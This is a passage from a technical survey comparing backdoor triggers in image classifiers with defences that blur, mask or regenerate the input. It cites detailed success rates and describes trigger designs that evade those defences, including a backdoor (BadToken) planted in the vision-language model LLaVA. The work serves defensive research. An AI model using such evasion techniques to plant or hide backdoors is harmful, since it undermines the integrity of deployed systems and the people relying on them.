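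They then designed an attack that uses compression to create the trigger, rather than one that only has to withstand it. Roughly, the attacker controls how the compression software distributes detail across the image, and the resulting pattern of slightly sharper and softer areas becomes the trigger. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of images in their main tests. After a second round of JPEG compression, the success rate was 89% to 96% at quality 75, depending on the pattern, and 73% to 80% at quality 50. After a 3×3 blur, it was 98.7%.

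A trigger tailored to one type of compression may not survive another, however. Li, Chen and Chen also optimised the Narcissus clean-label trigger to survive a particular neural compression program. Its success rate under that program rose from 23.5% to 67.5%, but under a second program it was only 11.1%. They tested only one trigger and one pair of programs, so other tailored triggers may transfer better, but the result suggests that a defender gains something by keeping the choice of compression secret.

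### Coarser triggers

Yang and colleagues' checkerboard shows how easily an attacker can respond to blur. They used a simple model of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, to find the faint pattern that stands out most. That pattern alternates at every pixel. The alternation makes it easy for a network to learn from very few examples, but also gives it the highest frequency an image can hold, so by the calculation above, blur should erase it.

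Yang and colleagues therefore tested a second version with squares 2 pixels wide. They also raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100, so the coarser pattern may not account for all of the improvement. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The clean accuracies are for the model with the 1-pixel trigger, and the other model's were within about 1.4 points. Each attack column gives the success rate at the trigger's training strength, then at double that strength, because an attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time.

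| Processing | Clean accuracy | 1-pixel squares | 2-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 0.5 pixels | 94.3 | 96.0 / 100 | 43.5 / 90.9 |
| Gaussian blur, 1 pixel | 93.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 70.8 / 99.8 |
| 5×5 averaging | 88.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 15.3 / 72.6 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 23.9 / 94.6 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.7 | 0.9 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 52.7 |

A 1-pixel blur almost completely stopped the original trigger and lowered clean accuracy by only about 1.5 points. With the same blur, the coarser trigger still worked on nearly every image at double strength. JPEG compression at quality 50 was the most effective setting in the table against the coarser trigger, but it still let through about half of the double-strength triggers.

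The pattern was similar on larger images. Yang and colleagues used photographs from 100 ImageNet classes at 224×224 pixels, and a 1-pixel blur reduced the original trigger's success rate from 83.8% to 12.5%. The coarser version, with 650 poisoned images instead of 520, still succeeded on 55.6% of blurred images, and on 84.4% when they made the trigger 1.5 times as strong.

How much of the trigger remains does not explain every result. Simple averaging over 3×3 pixels reduces both checkerboards to a ninth of their original strength, but the attack succeeded on 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images with 1-pixel squares and 23.9% with 2-pixel squares. The coarser trigger also succeeded more often after the stronger Gaussian blur than after the weaker one, perhaps because the stronger blur removed image details that would otherwise compete with the trigger.

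Even a defender who knew the exact pattern could not fully remove its effect. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the 1-pixel checkerboard each image contained and subtracted that amount. A linear detector like the one in the noise calculation would then score about zero, but the attack still succeeded on 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images, and on 89.2% at double strength. This may be partly because pixels cannot go below black or above white. The trigger is weaker where it reaches those limits, so subtracting the same amount everywhere leaves traces.

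Visible triggers need not depend on fine detail. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) attacks object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture rather than assigning one class to the whole image. The trigger is a plain blue square, 4 to 24 pixels wide, placed on the object. The attacker controls training and penalises the detector for confidently giving a triggered object its true label. The detector then either assigns the target class or overlooks the object, depending on the version of the attack.

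Dunnett and colleagues tested two detector designs on images compressed with JPEG at a range of quality settings. No setting substantially reduced attack success without seriously harming detection on clean images. For the version of the attack that assigns a target class, the best compromise was quality 25, which is very strong compression. The attack still succeeded on more than 60% of the triggered objects, and the detectors found the true class for fewer than 45%. JPEG discards fine detail, which a solid square has little of but which detectors need to recognise small or distant objects.

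## Can a trigger be located and masked out?

A solid square trigger survives blurring and compression, but it covers only a small part of the image. A defender can paint over it and leave the other pixels unchanged, whereas blurring damages the whole image. To do this, the defender first has to find a pattern they have never seen.

### Covering one region at a time

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simple search called NEO, which covers one square of the image at a time and reruns the classifier. If covering a square changes the predicted class, the square may contain the trigger, and NEO returns the new class. A yellow cover would not disable a yellow trigger, so NEO uses the image's dominant colour, which the trigger is unlikely to share.

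Covering a square can change the prediction even if the square held no trigger, as covering the "3" on a 30 km/h sign could. NEO therefore pastes the suspicious pixels onto clean images the user has kept, and treats the pixels as a trigger only if most of those images also change class. In tests on three backdoored models and more than 3,000 images, NEO detected and corrected about 88% of the triggered images on average, in as little as 4.4 milliseconds per image.

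The method assumes that one small square can cover the whole trigger. Even then, trying every position quickly becomes expensive. A 3×3 square has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image. A 15×15 square has 210 × 210 = 44,100 positions in a 224×224 image. A defender who does not know the trigger's size and tries every square up to 15 pixels wide needs about 700,000 predictions for a single image. Moving the cover in larger steps reduces the number, but the cover may then hide only part of the trigger. (PatchCleanser, a defence with a provable guarantee, avoids this by using masks large enough to overlap.)

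According to *Mask and Restore*, a model may still return the target class when a mask hides only part of an irregular trigger. A small square can cover at most one of the label-consistent attack's four corner marks. Udeshi and colleagues list such distributed triggers as NEO's main weakness.

Sample-specific triggers also defeat the pasting check. In the input-aware attack, a network draws a different coloured shape on each image, and the shape works only on that image. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, trained CIFAR-10 models this way, and the models correctly classified 88.7% of images carrying a trigger made for another image. NEO would therefore classify a real trigger as harmless. Do and colleagues also tried three ways of reconstructing these triggers from the model, and none recovered the original shapes.

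### Using the network's own heatmap

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) locates the trigger by examining the network's internals rather than by search. A trigger overrides the rest of the image, so it should be the region with the most influence on the output. Februus cuts out that region and fills the gap before the model classifies the image.

To find the region, Februus uses GradCAM, a tool for explaining a classifier's decisions. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern appears in the image. GradCAM measures how much the score of the predicted class would rise if the values in a map rose, and averages this into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

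heatmap = max(0, Σ αᵢ·aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a feature map and αᵢ is its weight. Suppose there are two maps, with weights 0.8 and −0.1. At the trigger, the maps have values 5 and 0, so the heatmap is 0.8 × 5 = 4. At the object, they have values 0.5 and 3, so the heatmap is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.1. Februus rescales the heatmap so that its highest value is 1, which leaves the trigger at 1 and the object at 0.025. With a threshold of 0.7, it replaces only the trigger with a grey box.

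The grey box itself can cause the classifier to make errors. Doan and colleagues found that removal without repair reduced accuracy by as much as 10%, so they trained a generative adversarial network to fill the gap. The generator fills in the missing region, while two other parts are trained to distinguish the result from a real photograph, one using the whole image and the other using the filled region. Training requires only unlabelled images with gaps cut at random places.

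The attacks all succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Images | Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower, 8×8 pixels | 90.8 | 90.2 | 0.3 | 90.1 |
| German traffic signs | Post-it note | 96.8 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| Belgian traffic signs | Flower, 32×32 pixels | 97.0 | 95.6 | 0.1 | 97.0 |
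| Faces | Flag badge or tattoo | 91.9 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 91.8 |

On both sets of traffic signs, the model did slightly better on repaired triggered images than on repaired clean ones. This is probably because the most influential region of a clean image is part of the sign itself, so Februus cuts out something the classifier needs.

Februus takes only 6 to 30 milliseconds per image, but it is not a black-box defence because GradCAM requires the network's weights. It also needs a suitable threshold. A lower threshold removes a larger area, which is more likely to include the whole trigger but destroys more of a clean image. Doan and colleagues used labelled images to choose a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 for each task, keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%.

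Retests in *Mask and Restore* show how much depends on this choice. They used newer versions of GradCAM, because the original did not suit deeper networks. On German traffic signs with a 2×2 white square as the trigger, one version gave these results, in per cent:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45.0 | 1.6 | 91.5 |
| 0.7 | 65.5 | 18.4 | 79.2 |
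| 0.8 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 22.4 |

None of the three thresholds both stops the attack and preserves clean accuracy. With ResNet-50 on faces, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 65%, although the model recognised almost 90% of the repaired triggered faces. Clean faces have no trigger, so the heatmap highlights the features that identify the person, and masking removes them.

### Attempts to mislead the heatmap

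Doan and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Februus works. One such attacker trains the network to keep the trigger out of the heatmap by adding a penalty of γ·‖heatmap‖² to the training loss for each poisoned image, where γ sets the penalty's weight. On the Belgian signs, a small γ had little or no effect, and Februus still removed the trigger. A large γ made the trigger harder to find, but it also reduced attack success and clean accuracy. The network's average confidence in its predictions fell below 20%, which a defender could notice.

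The low confidence may result from this particular penalty. The heatmap is large wherever the image influences the output, so the simplest way to shrink it is to make the output depend less on the image overall. A subtler attacker would move the heatmap to a different region. Doan and colleagues also tried this and reported similar trends, but gave no figures.

The attacker can also add noise to the image at test time to move the heatmap. Such noise moved the heatmap to a region the attacker chose, but noise strong enough to do this on triggered images also stopped the trigger from working. The noise had to cover the whole image, which is hard to do on a real road sign. It remained unclear whether an attacker could achieve the same by altering only the trigger.

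Changing the trigger's design had mixed results:

- A trigger in several pieces still succeeded on only 0.3% of face images after Februus, because the heatmap can mark several regions at once.
- A Post-it note covering 25% of a traffic sign succeeded on 1.9%, but the model recognised only 80.6% of the repaired signs. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image.
- A trigger that works only on certain people's faces succeeded on 15.2%, down from 98.0%, and recovered accuracy was 83.6%. Here the network has to combine the trigger with the face, so the heatmap may be less concentrated on the trigger.

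### Searching with a masked autoencoder

*Mask and Restore* describes BDMAE, a method that searches for the trigger using only the class the model returns. It hides large random parts of the image instead of one small square, and fills them in with a masked autoencoder. The autoencoder is a network that divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid and has learned to predict the hidden cells from the visible ones. BDMAE uses a published autoencoder trained on ImageNet, without further training.

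Even when a mask hides 75% of the cells, the restored picture usually shows the same object. A trigger is unrelated to the rest of the picture, so the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce it. BDMAE uses this difference to find the trigger in five steps.

1. **Random masks.** BDMAE makes five rounds of five masks, each hiding 147 of the 196 cells. It restores the image under each mask and asks the model to classify all 25 results.
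2. **Image score.** In each round, it assembles a picture from restored cells only and compares it with the original. The comparison uses structural similarity, a measure of how well local brightness, contrast and pattern agree, which is 1 for identical regions. A cell's score is 1 minus its similarity, averaged over the five rounds, so a cell that the autoencoder restored very differently scores high.
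3. **Label score.** For each cell, BDMAE counts the masks that both hid the cell and changed the predicted class, and divides by 25.
4. **Refinement.** Most triggers are connected shapes, so BDMAE next tests groups of neighbouring cells. It takes the highest-scoring cells and selects half of them, starting from the top one and giving preference to cells next to those already selected. It then restores the selected half and classifies the result. If the prediction changes, it adds 0.05 to the scores of the selected half and subtracts 0.05 from the other half. If not, it does the opposite. It repeats this ten times for each of the two scores.
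5. **Repair.** BDMAE averages the two scores and restores the image five times, hiding all cells that score at least 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 in turn. If the lowest threshold would hide more than a quarter of the image, it raises all five. It then averages the restored versions of each hidden cell and leaves the remaining cells untouched.

The whole procedure takes about 47 predictions: one for the original image, 25 for the random masks, 20 for refinement and one for the repaired image.

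The label score needs refinement because a random mask is much less likely to hide a trigger that spans several cells. On CIFAR-10, a cell corresponds to about 2.3 × 2.3 pixels of the original image. A 2×2 trigger in the corner fits inside one cell, so a random mask hides it with a probability of 0.75. A 3×3 trigger overlaps four cells, and a mask hides all four with a probability of about 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. Of the 25 masks, about 19 hide the smaller trigger and about 8 hide the larger one.

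Suppose that the prediction changes only when a mask hides the whole trigger. A harmless cell then ties with the trigger's label score if it is also hidden in all of those masks. About 19 of the 25 masks hide the one-cell trigger, so the chance of a tie is 0.75¹⁹ ≈ 0.4% for each harmless cell, and on average fewer than one of the 195 other cells ties. Only about 8 masks hide the whole four-cell trigger, so the chance rises to 0.75⁸ ≈ 10%. About 19 of the 192 other cells then tie, and BDMAE cannot yet distinguish them from the trigger. A 16-cell trigger is even harder to locate, because each mask has only a 1% chance of hiding all of it, and in most cases none of the 25 masks does.

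The image score does not have this problem, because a large trigger looks different from its restoration even if no single mask hides all of it. The score is weaker on tiny triggers, which barely change the similarity. With a single coloured pixel as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the image score alone left attack success at 20.0%, while the label score alone reduced it to 0.5%.

### How well BDMAE works

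The main tests in *Mask and Restore* used local triggers, from single pixels to 15×15 icons. Attack success averaged below 5% on every dataset with both the Base autoencoder, which has 12 encoder layers, and the Large one, which has 24. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Images | Clean, no defence | Clean, Base | Recovered, Base | Clean, Large | Recovered, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
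| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| German traffic signs | 98.5 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| Faces | 95.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

BDMAE lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on small images. On 100 ImageNet classes, the drop is 23 points with the Base autoencoder and 13 with the Large one, which restores detail better. Accuracy fell about as much for models without a backdoor, so the drop comes from the repair rather than the backdoor.

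The image score is partly responsible for the lower clean accuracy. Large photographs contain fine detail that the autoencoder cannot reproduce exactly, so many harmless cells look suspicious and BDMAE replaces them. With the Large autoencoder and the label score alone, clean accuracy on the 100 classes was about 73%, compared with 69.5% for the full method. BDMAE uses the same settings for every dataset because a defender with a single test image has no way to tune them, but these settings reduce clean accuracy on these photographs.

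Irregular triggers are harder to remove. BDMAE with the Base autoencoder reduced the success rate of the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 10.5% and recovered 81.8% of the images. On traffic signs, the attack still succeeded 21.4% of the time with the Base autoencoder and 27.4% with the Large one.

A cruder defence can work better against a faint trigger. When the trigger was a barely visible 15×15 patch of noise on the ten ImageNet classes, BDMAE with the Large autoencoder left attack success at 14.3% and recovered 73.1% of the images. ShrinkPad, which does not need to locate the trigger, left attack success at 4.8% and recovered 83.3%.

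BDMAE is designed only for local triggers. If a trigger covers the whole image, every mask leaves a quarter of it visible, and the autoencoder fills the gaps using cells that contain the trigger. *Mask and Restore* suggests transforming the whole image first in such cases. BDMAE also failed in some of the tests Chen and colleagues later ran for REFINE.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, likewise argue that local repair cannot remove an overlay blended into the whole image. They also object to the number of predictions BDMAE needs, since users of an online service may have to pay for each one. For visible patches, they use a separate segmentation network to find regions that do not fit the rest of the image, then fill them in without querying the classifier.

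### Testing whole regions

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses NEO's method of hiding one region and checking the prediction, but bases the regions on the image's content. Its defence, TRIM, finds them with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool that divides an image into objects, parts and textures. CIFAR-10 images are too small for this tool, so TRIM first enlarges them to 224×224 pixels, which turns a 3×3 trigger into a 21×21 square with clear edges.

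TRIM ignores regions that take up more than a quarter of the image, because they are likely to be the main object or the background. It removes each remaining region in turn, fills the gap and runs the classifier on the result. It fills gaps in small images by spreading in the colours of nearby pixels, and uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for large images. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repairs all the suspicious regions together in the original image and classifies the result.

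On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average attack success across five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten ImageNet classes, average attack success across five attacks fell from 78.5% to 5.1%, and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. Excluding one ImageNet attack that succeeded on only 10.5% of images before the defence, average attack success fell from 95.5% to 4.8%. The main comparisons omit recovered accuracy, so they do not show how often the classifier chose the right class after an attack was blocked.

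Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested larger and more scattered triggers on CIFAR-10. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those for the standard 3×3 square.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, TRIM | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square | 91.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 | 3.3 |
| 7×7 square | 82.3 | 87.2 | 99.0 | 0.6 |
| Two separate triggers | 89.7 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 3.5 |
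| One trigger in scattered pieces | 86.5 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 2.0 |
| A different shape for each image | 90.6 | 86.0 | 98.1 | 16.3 |

The larger square was easier to stop, probably because it forms a more distinct region. But clean accuracy for that trigger is 5 points higher with TRIM than without it. Repairing clean images should not raise accuracy, so the undefended figure may come from a poorly trained model or a different test set.

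A trigger split into scattered pieces is a problem for TRIM only if the network still predicts the target class when some pieces are missing. If most of the pieces are required, removing one changes the prediction, and TRIM finds it. Two complete triggers for the same class are harder to find because removing either one leaves the other active, so the prediction stays the same and TRIM marks neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation and do not treat their two-trigger result as a guarantee. In their worked examples, one trigger was stronger, so removing it changed the prediction.

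TRIM finds about 4 regions in a CIFAR-10 image and 52 in an ImageNet image, so it needs roughly 6 and 54 predictions respectively, including one each for the original and repaired images. It stores a numerical description of every region it tests and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, it tested only 10% of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet. Filling gaps with Stable Diffusion is the slowest step, and processing an ImageNet image took about 7 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

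TRIM's clean accuracy depends more on its settings than the headline results suggest. In a separate test on ImageNet images with a 24×24 patch, clean accuracy was 78.5% when TRIM could repair only a small share of the candidate regions (a setting of 0.15). It fell to 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.5, because TRIM removed more of the actual content. Clean accuracy also fell, from 73.1% to 24.9%, when TRIM reused verdicts for regions with a similarity of 0.80 instead of requiring 0.95, presumably because it mistook harmless regions for triggers it had seen before. These figures do not support Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's description of TRIM as robust across a wide range of settings.

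TRIM's results against "Blended" triggers do not show that it can handle overlays like the Hello Kitty cartoon. The main comparison used 3×3-pixel triggers, so its blended trigger was presumably a small, partly transparent patch. A faint overlay across the whole picture has no outline for the segmentation tool to find, and a region large enough to contain it would exceed TRIM's limit of a quarter of the image.

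## Can a generative model rebuild the image without the trigger?

BDMAE rebuilds only the parts of an image that look suspicious, so it cannot remove a trigger that covers the whole image. Other defences rebuild the entire image. They damage it with noise, blurring or downscaling, then restore the lost detail with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Ideally, the model restores the object but not the trigger, because only the object resembles its training images.

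### Adding noise and removing it again

Most of these defences use a diffusion model. During its training, a program adds noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. After t steps, the noisy image is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x is the original image and ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value ᾱ_t starts at 1 and falls almost to 0 by the last step, when only noise is left. An image generator starts from pure noise and works backwards to a new picture, whereas a defender adds noise to the incoming image for a limited number of steps and works backwards from there. DiffPure, a defence against adversarial examples proposed in 2022, uses this procedure.

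At each backward step, the network estimates the noise, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the image:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the estimated noise. This estimate is rough when there is a lot of noise, so the model removes only a little at a time and then estimates again.

If ε̂ were equal to ε, the formula would return the original image with the trigger still in it. Purification therefore relies on the network making mistakes about the trigger. A faint, irregular trigger looks much like noise, so the network tends to remove both. A bold patch stays visible under light noise, so the network may restore it. Heavy noise hides the patch but also hides parts of the object, which the network then has to generate.

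*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used 20 of a possible 1,000 noise steps for faint triggers and up to 120 for bold ones. With its noise schedule and the usual scaling of pixel values, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 5 brightness levels after 20 steps and about 25 after 120.

They also proved that each extra step makes a triggered image harder to distinguish from its clean version, but not that 20 or 120 steps are enough. The faint whole-image change in the earlier noise calculation, with a norm of 1.1, would still have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 53 after 20 steps and 11 after 120, so an ideal detector would find it easily. The method works in practice because backdoored networks are not ideal detectors. When Yang, Jia and colleagues added noise without removing it, WaNet's success rate fell from 91.1% to 5.4%, but the model recognised only 43.7% of the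 triggered images. Removing the noise with the diffusion model raised that share to 88.9% and left attack success at 5.6%.

### How the amount of noise changes the result

Yang, Jia and colleagues tested different numbers of steps on CIFAR-10 against five faint triggers: Blended, WaNet, BppAttack, the sample-specific attack that hides a string, and a smooth low-frequency pattern. The table gives their averages as percentages.

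| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.1 | 62.5 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 90.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 82.3 | 83.0 | 1.7 |

Increasing the noise up to 20 steps removes more of the triggers with little loss of clean accuracy. Beyond 20 steps, attack success stays the same and clean accuracy falls, because the model starts replacing details the classifier needs. The averages do not quite match the main results for the same settings, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

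The detail that a diffusion model invents comes from its training images. Yang, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs of 100 celebrities and a BadNets trigger. Clean accuracy was 94.4% for the undefended classifier, 92.1% with a diffusion model trained on faces, and 55.5% with one trained on ImageNet's general photographs. Attack success was below 2% with either diffusion model, so a defender who measured only that would miss the drop in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on faces raised clean accuracy to 88.6%, but this requires suitable images.

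Two research groups have tested light diffusion purification by itself, both using 20 noise steps on CIFAR-10 and the same type of classifier. One group tested the first stage of SampDetox, and the other tested the last stage of BDFirewall, the defence by Li, Zhu and colleagues whose patch-finding step appeared in the previous section. Each table cell gives attack success, then recovered accuracy, in per cent.

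| Trigger | Yang, Jia and colleagues | Li, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5.6 / 88.9 | 1.4 / 84.5 |
| BppAttack | 6.2 / 84.8 | 1.0 / 83.0 |
| Blended (Hello Kitty) | 1.9 / 86.7 | 53.1 / 39.4 |
| BadNets, 3×3 | 6.6 / 88.2 | 95.0 / 5.0 |
| Input-aware | 3.8 / 85.6 | 93.2 / 6.2 |
| SIG | 92.3 / 9.5 | 98.9 / 1.0 |

Both groups found that light purification removes WaNet and BppAttack but not SIG, whose broad stripes look nothing like pixel noise. They disagree completely about BadNets and the input-aware attack, although both used 3×3 patches for BadNets, so a defender should not count on light noise to remove a patch. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from the diffusion models or from how strongly each classifier had learned its trigger.

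### SampDetox: more noise where the image changed most

To choose the amount of noise, Yang, Jia and colleagues first measured how much noise it took to change the prediction for triggered images. They tested 200 CIFAR-10 images with each of ten attacks. Faint triggers always failed under light noise, while the triggers that withstood it were all highly visible. SampDetox therefore treats the whole image lightly, then looks for visible triggers and treats those areas more heavily:

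1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and removes it with the diffusion model.
2. It compares the result with the incoming image around each pixel, using structural similarity, the measure BDMAE uses. A visible trigger should have changed more than the rest of the picture, because the diffusion model has not learned to draw it.
3. It adds noise again, giving each pixel up to 120 steps according to how much its surroundings changed.
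4. It removes this noise, starting at step 120. A pixel with only 60 steps of noise stays as it is until the process reaches step 60.

The second round greatly improved results against visible triggers but hardly changed them for faint ones. SIG's success rate fell from 92.3% to 11.0%, and recovered accuracy rose from 9.5% to 65.1%. For TrojanNN, which used a picture of an apple as its trigger, attack success fell from 46.9% to 1.9% and recovered accuracy rose from 35.5% to 90.0%. In a separate test on visible triggers, attack success stopped falling at about 120 steps, while recovered accuracy dropped from 85.2% at 120 steps to 77.0% at 250.

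Li, Zhu and colleagues objected to how Yang, Jia and colleagues defined visibility in SampDetox. The definition averages structural similarity over the whole image, so a small patch counts as faint even though it completely replaces the pixels underneath. By this measure, the BadNets square was less visible than the Hello Kitty overlay. SampDetox does compare individual areas when it runs, but this only exposes a patch if the first round changes it. If the diffusion model redraws the patch accurately, that area looks harmless and receives little extra noise.

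The same problem arises with triggers that resemble ordinary images. Yang, Jia and colleagues tested a composite attack, in which the trigger is two natural pictures placed together. SampDetox reduced the attack's success rate only from 90.2% to 37.3%, with a recovered accuracy of 38.5%, because the diffusion model could restore both pictures.

### ZIP: blur first, then restore

Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) damages the image by blurring it instead of relying on noise alone. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a defence for models that a user can query but not inspect. ZIP uses a ready-made diffusion model and needs no examples of the trigger.

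Without guidance, a diffusion model could turn a blurred image of a cat into a different cat or a dog. Shi and colleagues therefore use the blurred image to guide each step of the restoration. Roughly, the blurred image determines the broad shapes and colours, and the diffusion model adds the fine detail.

This division suggests that ZIP can remove triggers made of fine detail, because the blur erases them and the diffusion model has nothing from which to restore them. A smooth or solid trigger partly survives the blur and becomes part of the guidance. Miah and Bi compared ZIP with their own Lite-BD on CIFAR-10, and their results fit this pattern. ZIP held six of their ten attacks, including WaNet, Blended and BppAttack, to success rates of about 10% or less. But SIG still succeeded on 92.0% of images, a smooth low-frequency trigger on 74.8%, and BadNets and the label-consistent attack on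 100%.

### Lite-BD: resize, then search for the trigger's frequency

Miah and Bi wanted a faster alternative to diffusion models. They chose downscaling because it had reduced attack success most in their preliminary comparison of ten transformations, and they enlarge the image with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail to small pictures. One version of Lite-BD uses Real-ESRGAN for this and another uses SwinIR, both of them ready-made networks. The full procedure depends on the model's predictions:

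1. Lite-BD records the model's prediction for the incoming image.
2. It shrinks the image by a random factor, enlarges it with the super-resolution network and asks the model to classify the result. If the class has changed, Lite-BD returns this image and stops.
3. If not, it applies the band-by-band frequency filtering described earlier to the resized image. If removing any band changes the class, it sharpens the edges of the filtered image and returns it.
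4. If the class never changes, Lite-BD assumes the image is clean and returns the original.

Lite-BD treats any change of class as evidence of a trigger. For a clean image that the model classified correctly, every change is an error. Suppose that resizing changes the class of 4% of such images, and that removing each of ten frequency bands changes the class of another 1%. Lite-BD would then misclassify 14% of them, even though no single test affected more than 4%. Accuracy is unaffected on clean images that pass every test, because the model classifies the original image.

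The rule can also correct clean images that the model had misclassified, which may be why clean accuracy rose slightly for some models. For the SIG model on CIFAR-10, it rose from 86.6% to 88.8%. With triggered images, the new class may still be wrong. After the Real-ESRGAN version processed SIG images, 35.6% still went to the target class and 42.8% to the true class, so about a fifth went to other wrong classes.

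Miah and Bi compared the defences against ten attacks on three datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Each cell gives average clean accuracy, recovered accuracy and attack success, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 69.6 / 36.0 / 39.0 | 28.1 / 20.2 / 45.1 | 8.2 / 5.6 / 17.3 |
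| ZIP | 87.9 / 51.2 / 40.4 | 86.7 / 56.8 / 36.9 | 92.9 / 70.3 / 38.0 |
| SampDetox | 77.9 / 49.8 / 29.4 | 84.3 / 71.3 / 23.3 | 87.5 / 78.3 / 24.2 |
| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 88.2 / 82.1 / 7.2 | 73.4 / 64.2 / 11.3 | 82.6 / 68.0 / 20.0 |
| Lite-BD, SwinIR | 86.3 / 73.6 / 8.3 | 79.3 / 59.9 / 17.5 | 90.6 / 62.3 / 27.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the Real-ESRGAN version was best on all three measures. It took about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

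The other datasets were harder. On Fashion-MNIST, the same version still had the lowest attack success, but clean accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, and for the BppAttack model it fell from 94.9% to 54.7%. The super-resolution networks probably learned mainly from colour photographs, which would make them less suitable for small greyscale images of shirts and shoes.

On traffic signs, BadNets still succeeded on 54.4% of images after the Real-ESRGAN version, compared with 24.2% after SampDetox. Miah and Bi wrote that this version had the lowest average attack success on traffic signs, but their table lists 17.3% for ShrinkPad and 20.0% for Lite-BD. ShrinkPad's lower figure has little value, however, because ShrinkPad left the classifier unable to recognise most clean signs. Miah and Bi also noted that ZIP and SampDetox had an advantage because their diffusion models had been trained on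 the same kinds of images as those in the test datasets.

### Why a larger patch may survive

Much of Lite-BD's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from its results against patch triggers. ZIP failed completely against BadNets, and SampDetox left the attack's success rate at 98.8%, while the Real-ESRGAN version of Lite-BD reduced it to 2.4%. Miah and Bi used a 6×6 patch and suggested that diffusion models may reconstruct a trigger of that size. They did not test other sizes, but comparing their results with those of other papers gives the idea some support. The attack success rates below are for BadNets on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

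| Patch | Tested by | After ZIP | After SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | Yu and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3×3 | Yang, Jia and colleagues | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| 3×3 | Li, Zhu and colleagues | 81.1 | 14.1 |
| 6×6 | Miah and Bi | 100 | 98.8 |

Both defences did worse as the patch grew, and a blur leaves more of a large patch intact. But the two tests of ZIP with 3×3 patches gave very different results, so size is not the only factor. The choice of model may explain some of the difference. Yang, Jia and colleagues ran ZIP with the same diffusion models as SampDetox, whereas Li, Zhu and colleagues used a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as ZIP's designers recommend.

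Patches also survived ZIP in a test on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures in text rather than classifying them. *BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that, in one example, made LLaVA describe two dogs, one in a Santa hat, as two cats. The researchers added noise, patches, watermarks or logos to pictures as triggers, purified the pictures with ZIP and asked the model for captions. ZIP weakened the attack but did not stop it. The restored pictures looked much like the originals, and the trigger often reappeared with most of its features, especially when it was a patch.

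### BDFirewall: a separate network for each kind of trigger

Li, Zhu and colleagues concluded that one restoration process cannot handle every trigger. Their defence, BDFirewall, uses three in sequence, and the first two rely on networks trained on artificial triggers.

The first stage is the patch repair described earlier. Its segmentation network learns from clean images with random shapes and patterns pasted on.

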